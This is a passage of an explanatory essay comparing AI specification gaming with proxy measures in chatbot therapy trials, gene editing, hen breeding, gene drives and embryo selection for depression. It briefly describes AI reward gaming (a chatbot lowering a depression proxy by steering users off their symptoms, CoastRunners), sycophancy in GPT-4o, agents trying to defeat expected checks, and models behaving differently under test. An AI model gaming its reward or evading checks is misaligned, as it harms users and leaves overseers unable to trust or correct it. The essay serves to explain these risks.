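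In a larger 2026 trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, depression scores had improved by 1.99 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, a modest gain, though the students' symptoms were fairly mild to begin with. Kai did not clearly beat group therapy on depression, but its users gained more in wellbeing than either of the other groups. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that about 35 per cent of each group had dropped out by the follow-up three months later. Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* adds that the difference in depression was no longer significant after adjustment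 for other variables.

Other trials found no benefit. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, researchers gave the chatbot Wysa to patients who were waiting for therapy from the National Health Service in London. Depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, but only 76 people took part and 30 of them dropped out. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) also reports no benefit, in women who were pregnant or had recently given birth.

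Two reviews that pool such trials reach similar averages. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.17 to 0.62. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combined 11 trials and found a reduction of 0.46, but the interval ran from a reduction of 1.02 to an increase of 0.10. The trials in the second review differed so much that its average is a poor predictor of any particular chatbot's effect. Overall, chatbots seem likely to reduce depression modestly, at least over a few weeks.

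### What nine questions leave out

The PHQ-9 is a much better measure of depression than a thumbs-up, but it is still a proxy. People rate how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms, including thoughts of death or self-harm, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). If a man sleeps and eats better but starts to have such thoughts nearly every day, his total can fall even though he is in more danger. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* that people who fill in the form alone have little chance to clarify an ambiguous answer, as they could with a clinician. In a trial where participants know who got the chatbot, those who liked it may describe their symptoms more favourably.

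Reducing people's symptoms doesn't guarantee that their lives improve. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. Both chatbots lowered PHQ-9 depression scores by nearly half a standard deviation compared with no treatment, and the therapy chatbot did no better than ChatGPT. Neither produced a significant change in wellbeing or in how much depression interfered with people's lives, though the trial was too small to rule out modest gains on those scales. The opposite pattern appeared in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial on several campuses in which a wellbeing app improved flourishing but not depression, perhaps because few participants were depressed to begin with.

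Some developers want to measure depression without asking people to fill out a questionnaire. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue (2026)* used data from 3,953 users of the therapy app Ash to train models that estimate a person's score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, from conversations. These estimates could help staff notice someone who is getting worse. If they were used to reward the chatbot, they would be a proxy for the PHQ-9 score, which is itself a proxy for wellbeing, and the chatbot could raise its reward by steering people away from talking about their symptoms.

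### Harms that an average can hide

The evidence of harm from chatbots is worrying but mostly weak. Of the 119 papers Diel and colleagues found on the subject, 32 were general discussions without new data. In studies, people who depend emotionally on chatbots tend to have more symptoms, but unhappy people may also be more likely to become dependent. Reports of suicides and delusions after long conversations come from individual cases and lawsuits, which can't establish how often a chatbot was the cause. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of about 270 people, most found chatbots helpful and 11 per cent reported negative experiences, including sycophancy.

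*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the danger often develops over days or weeks, so testers should follow whole conversations instead of judging single replies. It also lists less dramatic harms, such as compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. Someone could suffer all of these and still give every reply a thumbs-up. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, the sociologist Sherry Turkle writes that therapists don't necessarily aim for patients to leave a session happier. They try to build a capacity for relationships and resilience, which a rating at the end of a chat can't measure.

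A trial meant to measure recovery would need more than a questionnaire. Clinicians could interview every participant without knowing which treatment each one received. Researchers could record whether participants went back to work, slept and saw their friends, and then take the chatbot away to see whether the improvement lasted. Comparing the chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT or a human therapist would show more than comparing it with a waiting list.

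Trials could still easily miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a 71 per cent chance that none of the 336 students assigned to Kai would be harmed, and a 90 per cent chance that none of the 106 people given Therabot would be. Outside a trial, rare harms could affect many people. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate, which nobody has independently verified, that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress. To find out whether a chatbot treats these people differently, its developer would have to examine their conversations separately, including the ones they rated highly.

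## How genetic interventions meet their target and still do harm

Animal breeders relied on proxies long before chatbot developers did. A breeder who wants a profitable flock may count each hen's eggs, but that count doesn't measure how the hens affect one another. Similarly, people who edit genes choose a DNA change they expect to benefit an animal or a child, but the change may have effects they did not consider. In other cases, the choice is sound, but the tool alters the DNA in a way nobody intended.

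"Unintended consequences" covers both kinds of harm. If the harm would not have occurred had the DNA changed exactly as planned and nowhere else, it came from an error of execution, which a laboratory may be able to detect by reading the DNA. If the harm would have occurred anyway, it came from an error of specification, because the plan was too narrow. Reading the DNA would not reveal this second kind of error, since the sequence can match the plan perfectly.

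### Changes that nobody specified

Horned cattle can injure one another and their handlers, so American dairy farmers routinely destroy the horn buds of young calves. Some cattle carry a natural genetic variant that leaves them hornless. The company Recombinetics copied this variant into cells from dairy bulls and cloned the edited cells, producing two bulls that never grew horns. Sequencing revealed no off-target changes.

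Young, Mansour and colleagues (2019, *Genomic and phenotypic analyses of six offspring of a genome-edited hornless bull*) bred one of these bulls with horned cows. All six calves were hornless, but four had also inherited bacterial DNA. The editors had delivered the variant on a plasmid, a small circle of bacterial DNA meant only as a template. In one of the bull's two copies of the edited region, the whole plasmid, about 3,900 letters long, had ended up beside the intended change.

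The first check missed the plasmid because the researchers compared the bull's DNA with a reference sequence for cattle, which contains no plasmid. A common laboratory test would also have missed it because of the plasmid's orientation. Young and colleagues found it by comparing the bull's DNA with the plasmid's own sequence. They saw no ill effects. One calf had an undescended testicle, but so did the bull, and the condition is moderately heritable.

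Off-target changes are hard to tell apart from natural mutations, because every calf is born with 30 to 40 mutations that neither parent had. Young and colleagues cite studies of edited sheep and goats in which new mutations were about as common as in unedited animals, although one of 54 edited sheep had a stretch of 2,400 DNA letters reversed. They argue that US rules, which treat each edit in an animal as a new drug, are out of proportion to the risk. Their argument is stronger for small mutations than for large insertions, because the natural rate of single-letter changes is little help in judging the danger of adding a whole plasmid.

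A gene inserted in the wrong place can seriously harm a patient. Boys with the inherited disease SCID-X1 lack a working copy of a gene that immune cells need, and without treatment they usually die in infancy. Starting in 1999, doctors in Paris and London took blood-forming cells from 20 of these boys, used a modified virus to add a working copy of the gene, and returned the cells. Most of the boys gained a functioning immune system. But the doctors could not control where the virus inserted the gene. In some cells it landed near a gene that promotes cell growth and switched that gene on. Five of the boys developed leukaemia, and one died.

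Each boy had received millions of treated cells, and a single bad insertion was enough to cause harm because a cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants. The plasmid in the cattle gave its carriers no such advantage, so it had little consequence. Researchers later redesigned the virus to make it less likely to activate nearby genes. This was the right kind of repair because the plan to supply the missing gene was sound and the error was in its execution.

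### Edits that go to plan

In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable a gene called CCR5. The gene makes a protein on the surface of certain white blood cells, and most strains of HIV use that protein to enter the cells. A natural version of the gene, delta-32, lacks 32 letters of DNA and produces no working protein. About 1 in 100 people of northern European descent have two copies of it. They strongly resist HIV and seem generally healthy, so CCR5 looked like a safe gene to disable.

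The edits did not reproduce the delta-32 mutation, and one twin kept a working copy of the gene. Even without these errors, the edit would not have blocked strains of HIV that enter cells through a different protein. The girls gained little from it at birth, because clinics could already prevent their father, who had HIV, from passing on the virus by washing the sperm. CCR5 also helps immune cells reach infected tissue, a function left out when the goal is only to disable the gene.

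The best-supported harm from losing CCR5 involves West Nile virus. People with two copies of the delta-32 mutation are over-represented among patients who fall ill with the virus, though they don't seem more likely to catch it. Evidence of a similar effect for tick-borne encephalitis is weaker, and studies of severe influenza have had conflicting results. A child without CCR5 therefore probably faces a higher risk from one or two infections, and the importance of that risk depends largely on where she lives.

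Wei and Nielsen (2019) made a much broader claim that did not hold up. Their paper, *CCR5-∆32 is deleterious in the homozygous state in humans*, reported that people with two copies of delta-32 had a 21 per cent higher death rate in the UK Biobank, a large health database. They presented the result as a warning about the unintended consequences of introducing mutations in people. Other researchers tried and failed to replicate the finding. A Harvard team then found that the genetic data had missed many people with two copies. Such an undercount can look like extra deaths, because people the test fails to identify seem to be missing from an ageing population.

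Wei and Nielsen retracted the paper in a note dated 8 October 2019, according to Live Science's *Widely Publicized Study on CRISPR Babies' Gene Mutation Now Retracted for Errors*. They acknowledged that they could have run tests to verify the result. In December, both joined the Harvard team in publishing *No statistical evidence for an effect of CCR5-∆32 on lifespan* (Maier, Akbari et al., 2019). So few people have two copies of delta-32 that a modest effect could go undetected even in a large database, but there is now no good evidence that it shortens lives.

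*Pleiotropy Complicates Human Gene Editing*, another 2019 analysis that predates the retraction, used data on about 361,000 people in the same database and concluded that delta-32 does more harm than good. It estimated the average effect of each additional copy across 131 diseases, so the result mostly reflects people with one copy, who far outnumber those with two. It therefore can't replace the retracted finding about people with no working CCR5.

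Growth-hormone pigs are a clearer case of harm. In the 1980s, researchers at the US Department of Agriculture gave pigs an extra growth-hormone gene so that they would produce leaner meat from less feed. They did, but many also had stomach ulcers, arthritis, enlarged hearts and kidney disease. Growth hormone acts throughout the body, and the researchers had aimed only at its effect on meat. Some of the harm arose because they could not precisely control how much hormone the pigs made. Finer control might have reduced it, but the goal would still not have included the pigs' health.

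In the Nautilus article *Gene Editing Must Reckon With the Unforeseen*, the data scientist Jim Kozubek argues that every version of a gene has trade-offs, so any edit may bring a weakness nobody can foresee. This is a reasonable warning about CCR5 and the pigs, but it is too broad as a general rule. The broken gene in SCID-X1 has no known advantage, and a child would lose nothing by having it cleanly repaired. It also matters whether a variant already exists in nature. Cattle had lived with the hornless variant for generations before anyone copied it, whereas the pigs had more growth hormone than any natural population. Delta-32 falls in between, because many people had lived with it, but mostly in northern Europe, where West Nile virus was rare.

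### The best layer in the cage

Selective breeding is the closest genetic match to specification gaming because, unlike a single edit, it involves a search. In each generation, the breeder measures many animals and lets the best scorers reproduce, so any trait that raises the score tends to spread, whether or not the breeder wanted it.

Imagine that nine hens share a cage and the breeder keeps the one that lays most. A hen may lay more because she is healthy, or because she drives the others away from the feed. Geneticists distinguish a hen's direct effect on her own laying, $D$, from her associative effect on the laying of each cage-mate, $A$. In a cage of $n$ hens, her total contribution is

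$$D + (n-1)A.$$

If a hen lays 10 more eggs than average but bullies her eight companions so that each lays 3 fewer, she changes the cage's total by $10 + 8 \times (-3) = -14$. A gentle hen who lays 4 more than average and doesn't affect her companions adds 4. A breeder who selects hens by their individual egg counts will choose the bully. The geneticist Bruce Griffing showed more generally that when genes that help an animal tend to harm its companions, selecting the best individuals makes the companions' lives worse.

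Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tried a different specification. He housed each family of hens, the daughters of one cock, in a shared cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on its combined results. He did not trim the hens' beaks, as farmers often do to limit pecking.

| Yearly result in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
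| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per surviving hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, because survival doubled while the daily rate of laying rose by about a third. Muir did not need to measure aggression, because a family that fought lost hens and eggs, which lowered its cage's total.

For comparison, Muir kept an unselected line in single cages, where 9.1 per cent of the hens died. By generation 6, the group-selected hens survived about as well in shared cages as the unselected hens did alone. But the experiment had no line bred by selecting individual hens, so it couldn't show how much damage ordinary breeding had done. A later comparison, described in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014), included such a line. Researchers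 took a new sample of the commercial line from which the group-selected hens had come, after its breeders had spent another 20 years selecting for output in single cages. The researchers put three lines in cages of 12 and recorded deaths up to 58 weeks of age.

| Line | Hens that died |
|---|---|
| Commercial line after 20 more years of selection in single cages | 89% |
| Earlier sample of the commercial line, bred at random since | 54% |
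| Hens selected as whole cages | 20% |

Of the three lines, the newer commercial hens laid the most eggs in single cages, but the group-selected hens laid the most in shared cages. Breeders who looked only at single-cage records would have seen steady progress and missed this difference, much as a manager who looked only at the depression clinic's results would have missed the neglect of the children's ward.

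The figures overestimate deaths on real farms, where farmers trim beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking. The researchers did neither, so that they could see the full effect of pecking. Trimming reduces deaths, but it also injures the birds and can leave them in lasting pain.

The commercial line is an imperfect example of specification gaming because the hens' aggression was a side effect of selection. A hen in a single cage has no other hens to peck, so aggression could not have raised her measured output. The trait either came with the genes for high output or spread because nothing selected against it. Choosing the best layers from shared cages would be closer to gaming, since a hen could then score well by bullying others. Breeding for output also does not always produce aggression. The review *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*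 cites evidence that hens selected for egg production are more aggressive, but that hens which use feed efficiently are less so.

A quail experiment that Muir and colleagues describe shows how small the fix can be. Breeders selected two lines of quail by each bird's own weight at 43 days. They caged one line in random groups of 16 and the other in family groups. The randomly caged line made no detectable progress, while the family-caged line gained far more weight and lost fewer birds to fighting and cannibalism (6.6 per cent against 8.5). An aggressive quail caged with its relatives is likely to live among other aggressive birds, which hold down its weight. The breeders measured the same trait in both lines, but in family cages a bird's weight partly reflected how its genes affected others.

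### Farm animals bred for yield

Breeding can also damage an animal in ways that have nothing to do with its companions. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, reviewed more than 100 publications, mainly on meat chickens, pigs and dairy cows. They explain that two traits can change together because one gene affects both (pleiotropy) or because separate genes lie close together on a chromosome and so tend to pass to the same offspring. The expected change in an unselected trait in one generation is

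$$CR_2 = i\,h_1 h_2\,r_g\,\sigma_2,$$

where $i$ measures how strictly breeders select, and $h_1^2$ and $h_2^2$ are the heritabilities of the selected and unselected traits (the share of their variation that comes from genes). The genetic correlation between the traits is $r_g$, and $\sigma_2$ is the standard deviation of the unselected one.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that the selection intensity is $i = 1$, the two traits have heritabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The tendency to weak legs then grows by 0.06 standard deviations per generation, which nobody would notice. If the rate stayed the same for 20 generations, the tendency would grow by 1.2 standard deviations, and the share of birds with a serious leg disorder could rise from 2.3 to about 21 per cent.

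Rauw and colleagues report several real differences of this size.

| Selected animals | Problem | Selected | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens, commercial strain of 1991 | Death by 42 days | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| The same strain | A disorder of the leg bone | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Turkeys bred for weight | Death in an outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial infection | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Boars bred for lean growth | Weak rear legs | 41.5% | 28.1% |

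The comparison chickens descended from a strain kept since 1957, and the commercial birds came from a different population, so selection may not explain the whole difference. The evidence on dairy cows is also mixed. In an experiment with 20 cows, those bred for high yield took 217 days to conceive after calving, compared with 74 days for the others. A larger experiment found no significant difference in the trend.

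Some of the chickens' extra weight came from a change in appetite. When researchers force-fed day-old chicks from lines bred for high and low weight, they could give the light chicks 150 per cent more than those chicks ate by choice. They could not overfeed the heavy chicks, which were apparently already eating as much as their guts could hold. Rauw and colleagues suggest that selection had damaged the brain's control of hunger. Selecting for high weight can favour chickens that never feel full as well as chickens that grow well.

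Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens during mating. Breeders switched to artificial insemination, which protected the hens but also removed a natural limit on breeding for weight, because turkeys too heavy to mate could now have offspring.

Breeders can repair some of this damage by changing what they select for. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural knowledge service, reports that breeders began to give health and reproduction much more weight when falling fertility in dairy cows became apparent around 2000. But van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, still found that breeding for output often harms livestock, especially in intensive farming.

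### How a gene drive spreads

Farmers choose which cows and hens reproduce, but nobody makes that choice after a gene drive is released. A drive can raise the share of offspring that inherit it from the usual half to more than 90 per cent, as GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) explains.

Many current gene drives use CRISPR, a gene-editing system in which a short piece of RNA guides a cutting enzyme to a matching DNA sequence of about 20 letters. The drive sits at the site that the enzyme cuts. When a mosquito inherits the drive from one parent, the enzyme cuts the ordinary chromosome from the other parent in the cells that form eggs or sperm. The cell repairs the break using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which copies the drive across, so nearly every egg or sperm carries it. Min and Church (2016), in *CRISPR, Gene Drive Technology, and Hope for the Future*, note that researchers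 had already tested such drives in yeast, fruit flies and mosquitoes.

To see how quickly a gene drive spreads, suppose it starts as 1 in 100 copies of the gene in a mosquito population. Assume also that the mosquitoes mate at random, the drive does them no harm, and it never fails to copy itself. A mosquito then passes on an ordinary copy only if both of its own copies are ordinary. A share $p$ of ordinary copies therefore becomes $p^2$ in the next generation, falling from 0.99 to about 0.98, then to about 0.96.

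| Generation | Share of an ordinary harmless gene | Share of the drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% |
| 6 | 1% | 47% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% |

A drive can also spread when it harms its carriers. While it is rare, nearly every carrier mates with an ordinary mosquito. In a population of steady size, each mosquito leaves two surviving offspring on average, so the number of carriers multiplies in each generation by

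$$2t(1-s),$$

where $t$ is the share of offspring that inherit the drive and $s$ is the share of its offspring that a carrier loses because of it. With ordinary inheritance, $t$ is 0.5 and any harmful gene declines. With $t$ at 0.95, the drive spreads unless it costs its carriers more than about 47 per cent of their offspring.

Researchers can use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes. Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford, has built a drive that disrupts a gene called doublesex. Females that inherit it from both parents lay no eggs, while males and females with one copy pass it on. Once the drive is common, few females can reproduce and the population collapses. Another approach leaves the mosquitoes alive but unable to transmit malaria. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool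 Against Malaria* (2026) describes such a project at Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute.

### How mosquitoes become resistant

Sometimes the cell joins the cut ends directly instead of copying the drive, and adds or loses a few DNA letters. The RNA guide then no longer matches the site, so the enzyme can't cut it and the drive can't copy itself there. Some wild mosquitoes may already have a variant that prevents cutting in the same way. If the altered gene still works, its carriers can reproduce normally while a growing share of the population cannot.

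Even a very rare resistant variant can then take over. If it starts as 1 in 10,000 copies of the gene and leaves twice as many descendants per generation as the alternatives, it will make up less than 10 per cent of copies after 10 generations but more than half after 14. An early drive from Imperial College London, which targeted a different fertility gene, spread through caged mosquitoes for several generations and then declined as resistant variants replaced it.

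Natural selection is the optimiser here, and the researchers did not choose what it favours. It favours mosquitoes that leave more descendants, while the researchers want fewer mosquitoes. The design therefore has a gap wherever a change would let a mosquito escape the drive without losing fertility, and a great many changes will arise in a large population.

Doublesex was a careful choice of target for this reason. The sequence the drive cuts hardly varies between mosquitoes, probably because nearly any change there also prevents females from reproducing, so a mutation that blocks the enzyme brings its carrier little benefit. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*, which largely follows Target Malaria's own account, reports that this drive controlled mosquitoes in large cages over the course of a year. In December 2025, the consortium published results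 for a version that also makes most offspring male. It eliminated caged populations, and no resistance appeared.

Cage experiments can miss rare resistance to a gene drive, just as chatbot trials can miss rare harms. If one in a million copies of the target gene blocks the drive and still works, an experiment with 10,000 mosquitoes has about a 2 per cent chance of including one. A wild population of 100 million would contain about 200 such copies.

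The Tanzanian approach does not aim to stop mosquitoes reproducing, so it puts less selective pressure on them to evolve resistance. But the drive has to carry an extra gene that acts against the malaria parasite, and a mutation could disable that gene while leaving the copying mechanism intact. The faulty drive would still spread, perhaps faster if the extra gene had been a burden to the mosquito. This is closer to specification gaming than ordinary resistance is, because the drive would still meet its target of spreading but would not protect anyone from malaria. The parasite could also evolve to survive the extra gene's effects.

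### Outside the cage

A gene drive that works perfectly could still cause harm if its goal was badly specified. Bats, birds, fish and spiders eat mosquitoes, and another insect might replace a species that disappeared. Federica Bernardini, a researcher at Imperial College London, told NewsGhana that environmental studies suggest the target species are not essential to food chains and that other species may fill similar roles without transmitting malaria. Only a few of the more than 3,500 mosquito species transmit the disease, according to NewsGhana's *Inside the science*, so the drive would not target most of them. But it could spread further than intended, because some of the targeted species interbreed with close relatives and mosquitoes cross borders. If a drive reduced malaria for years and then failed, people who had lost their immunity could face a severe outbreak.

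These worries have to be weighed against malaria, which killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures reported in UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition that monitors biotechnology in Burkina Faso, wants a moratorium because reducing mosquito numbers could affect the environment unpredictably. Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and later ended the project, citing biosafety risks among other reasons.

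Nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild, though Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030. Researchers in Uganda are studying contained mosquitoes that are modified to produce mostly male offspring but have no drive. Scientists from Imperial College London and the Ifakara Health Institute in Tanzania have shown that modified mosquitoes can block locally circulating malaria parasites. Gene drives can spread through caged populations and eliminate them, but there is no evidence yet that one reduces malaria among people.

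### How far the comparison with AI goes

The hen case most closely resembles that of the AI told to eradicate depression. In both, an optimiser raises a number that leaves out part of what people want, and a wider measure helps. Muir counted the whole cage's eggs, as the town could count the children's ward along with the clinic. A single edit is less similar because it involves no search. A gene drive does involve a search, by natural selection, but it works against the designers. A developer who finds a fault in an AI's reward can change the reward, but researchers can't stop natural selection from favouring mosquitoes with more descendants, so they have to design around it.

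Natural selection also can't plan. Mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides only after people had used them, whereas the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to defeat a check they only expected to face. Because selection can't plan, researchers can anticipate some of the ways mosquitoes might become resistant to a gene drive. A target site of 20 DNA letters allows only 60 single-letter changes. Longer changes add many more, but a laboratory can test the most likely ones. Nobody could make a similar list of the plans open to a capable AI agent. But AI can also go wrong without planning. The AI playing CoastRunners found the lagoon by trial and error, much as mosquito populations become resistant.

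A gene drive copies itself whenever its carriers breed, without further human help. An AI model needs computers and electricity, which people can usually withhold, so comparing it to a gene drive overstates how easily it would spread, but it understates how widely a flaw would be shared. Mutations accumulate in copies of a gene drive and will stop some of them from working, whereas copies of a model are identical and all share any flaw introduced in training. The flattery in GPT-4o, for example, was present for everyone who received the update.

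OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. Breeders needed many generations to change course on fertility in dairy cows, but they could because they controlled which animals bred. Young and colleagues' university destroyed the hornless bull and his five sons at the end of the study, since US rules barred them from the food supply. Nobody has that kind of control over wild mosquitoes. In principle, researchers could release a second gene drive to overwrite the first, but that would add another engineered gene to the population and would not bring back mosquitoes that had already disappeared. Similarly, a developer that has published a model's parameters for anyone to download can't delete other people's copies. The gene drive is a poor comparison for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, unless the model does irreversible damage before anyone stops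 it.

Testing is much faster for AI than for genetic interventions. A developer can run a model thousands of times in a day, while Young and colleagues had data on only one generation of calves four years after the edited bull's birth. But an AI agent may recognise a test and behave differently, which is why METR said it would worry more if a later model suddenly appeared much better behaved. Researchers don't have this problem with mosquitoes. Target Malaria can move from small cages to large ones that imitate natural conditions, compare the mosquitoes' lifespan and biting with those of wild ones, and use mathematical models to predict the spread. But it can't test a population of a hundred million mosquitoes in a cage, or include the bats that eat them.

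## Reducing depression by choosing or editing embryos

Parents who choose among embryos do what breeders do, on a tiny scale. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a clinic fertilises several eggs and transfers one or more embryos to the womb. Clinics have traditionally graded embryos on signs of health, and some now also offer polygenic scores for them, as The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains. Parents who hope for a child who will never be depressed can pick the embryo with the lowest polygenic score for depression.

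Choosing among five or ten embryos leaves little room for the clever ways a capable AI might find to satisfy a goal literally. But it reduces the number of depressed people without treating anyone, and the genetic score used to choose an embryo only weakly predicts how a particular child will feel.

### Hundreds of small effects

Geneticists describe the tendency to develop a disease as "liability", an imaginary scale on which everybody has a position. People develop the disease if their liability is above a certain threshold. Family, adoption and twin studies suggest that genes account for up to 40 per cent of the differences in liability to major depression.

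*Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations implicating cell types* (2025) compared the DNA of 688,808 people with major depression with that of about 4.4 million people without it, from 29 countries. The researchers found 697 associations at 635 places in the DNA, 293 of them new. Their polygenic scores explained at most 5.8 per cent of the differences in liability to depression among people of European ancestry, about a seventh of what genes may explain in total. If the 635 places shared that 5.8 per cent equally, each would account for about 0.009 per cent.

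To see what 5.8 per cent means for one person, suppose that 15 per cent of people become depressed at some point in their lives (estimates for rich countries range from about 7 to 21 per cent). Someone who scores higher than 98 per cent of the population then has a risk of about 28 per cent, while someone who scores lower than 98 per cent has a risk of about 6 per cent. The difference is large, but more than two-thirds of people with such high scores never become depressed. Progress Educational Trust's *Polygenic scores and PGT-P lost in translation* likewise argues that scores can describe a population well and still be poor guides to individuals.

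The diagnoses behind a score are imperfect too. Large genetic studies often classify people as depressed based on a medical record or their answer to a question about past illness. A score built on such data may partly predict who goes to a doctor.

### From strangers to siblings

Most tests of polygenic scores compare people from different families, whereas parents choosing between embryos are comparing siblings. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways a score can predict differences between strangers partly for the wrong reasons.

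Groups with different ancestry often live in different circumstances. If a region has high unemployment and people there share some harmless variants, a study may link those variants to depression. The variants would be useless for choosing between two embryos who would grow up in the same house. Parents' genes can also affect a child through the home. A mother with a high genetic risk may pass on some of her variants and also be depressed while she is raising the child, so the score's apparent accuracy reflects both effects. Finally, people tend to have children with partners who resemble them, so separate genetic influences occur together more often than they would by chance.

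Some scores work despite these problems. Herasight, a US company, developed scores for 17 diseases and tested them within families. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* reports no loss of accuracy for 16 of them. The exception was osteoporosis, according to Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*. This is evidence against the claim that scores generally fail between siblings, although Herasight sells embryo tests. Herasight argues that each score needs its own test within families, so a good result for diabetes doesn't establish how well a depression score works.

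Accuracy also depends on ancestry. Researchers build most scores from the DNA of people of European descent, and the scores predict less well for people more distantly related to that group. Herasight says its method narrows the gap but doesn't close it, particularly for people of African descent. Parents outside the best-studied groups may therefore pay the same price for a less accurate prediction.

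### The tests on sale

*Screening for depression opens the door to eugenics* (O'Malley, December 2026) reported that Herasight charges up to $50,000 to screen embryos for the risk of depression, autism, breast cancer, Huntington's disease and around 20 other conditions, and to predict their IQ. O'Malley noted that tests can reliably detect the mutation that causes Huntington's, but a depression score gives only a probability. Herasight's co-founder Tobias Wolfram has had bouts of anxiety and an "inability to enjoy things" since he was nine, and O'Malley found it understandable that he would want to spare a child the same experience.

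Herasight also sells a separate test called NeuroRisk, which looks for rare damaging mutations linked to autism, schizophrenia and intellectual disability. It is not a polygenic score, so evidence about NeuroRisk is of little use in judging the depression score. *В търсене на „перфектното бебе“*, a Bulgarian report from Vesti.bg, gives an example of the test's use. One of the company's geneticists and his wife had two viable embryos, which scored 88 and about 60 out of 100, and chose the one with the lower risk.

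Professional bodies mostly oppose using polygenic scores to choose embryos. The International Society of Psychiatric Genetics considers the scores for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and major depression too inaccurate for any clinical use. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic embryo screening "a nascent and unproven technology", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said in 2024 that the practice had developed too quickly on too little evidence.

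Nobody can yet check the predictions against the children's lives. In *IVF*, Polyakov's group assessed embryo scores by the standards for any medical screening test. Polyakov adds that researchers derived the scores from people now in their 50s and 60s. Those people grew up without smartphones and with different food, schools and health care. A variant that raised the risk of depression in their childhoods may matter more or less in the 2040s.

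### One embryo out of five

The liability scale allows an estimate of what the choice would achieve if the score worked as hoped. Suppose that a couple has five viable embryos, about the number in a typical IVF cycle, and that a child from a randomly chosen one would have a 15 per cent lifetime risk of depression. Assume also that the score explains 5.8 per cent of the variance in liability and is as accurate among siblings as in the general population.

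Herasight explains that the genetic variance between children of the same parents is about half that of the population, so the part of liability that the score predicts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.058/2} = 0.17$ among the embryos. The lowest of five values drawn from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos reduces expected liability by $1.16 \times 0.17$, or about 0.198.

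On a liability scale with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold that 15 per cent of people exceed is 1.036. The child's risk becomes

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.036 + 0.198}{0.992}\right) \approx 0.107,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$. The 0.992 allows for the fact that the chosen embryos vary slightly less than embryos in general.

If 1,000 couples did this, about 107 of their children would become depressed instead of 150. About 23 couples would have to choose by the score to prevent one case. The next table shows the results for different numbers of embryos and strengths of the score.

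| Liability explained by the score | Embryos | Lifetime risk | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 2 | 12.8% | 2.2 points | 15% |
| 5.8% | 5 | 10.7% | 4.3 points | 29% |
| 5.8% | 10 | 9.5% | 5.5 points | 37% |
| 2.9% | 5 | 11.9% | 3.1 points | 21% |
| 1% | 5 | 13.1% | 1.9 points | 12% |

A score that explains half as much of the variance still gives about 70 per cent of the benefit, because the benefit is proportional to the square root of the variance explained. Weak prediction therefore isn't a complete objection to embryo selection. Selecting embryos with a score that is nearly useless for predicting one person's future can still reduce the average risk across many families.

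These figures are optimistic. They are based on the assumptions that every embryo would lead to a birth if transferred and that the parents consider only depression when choosing. They also depend on the score working as well in the child's generation and ancestry group as in the people who supplied the data.

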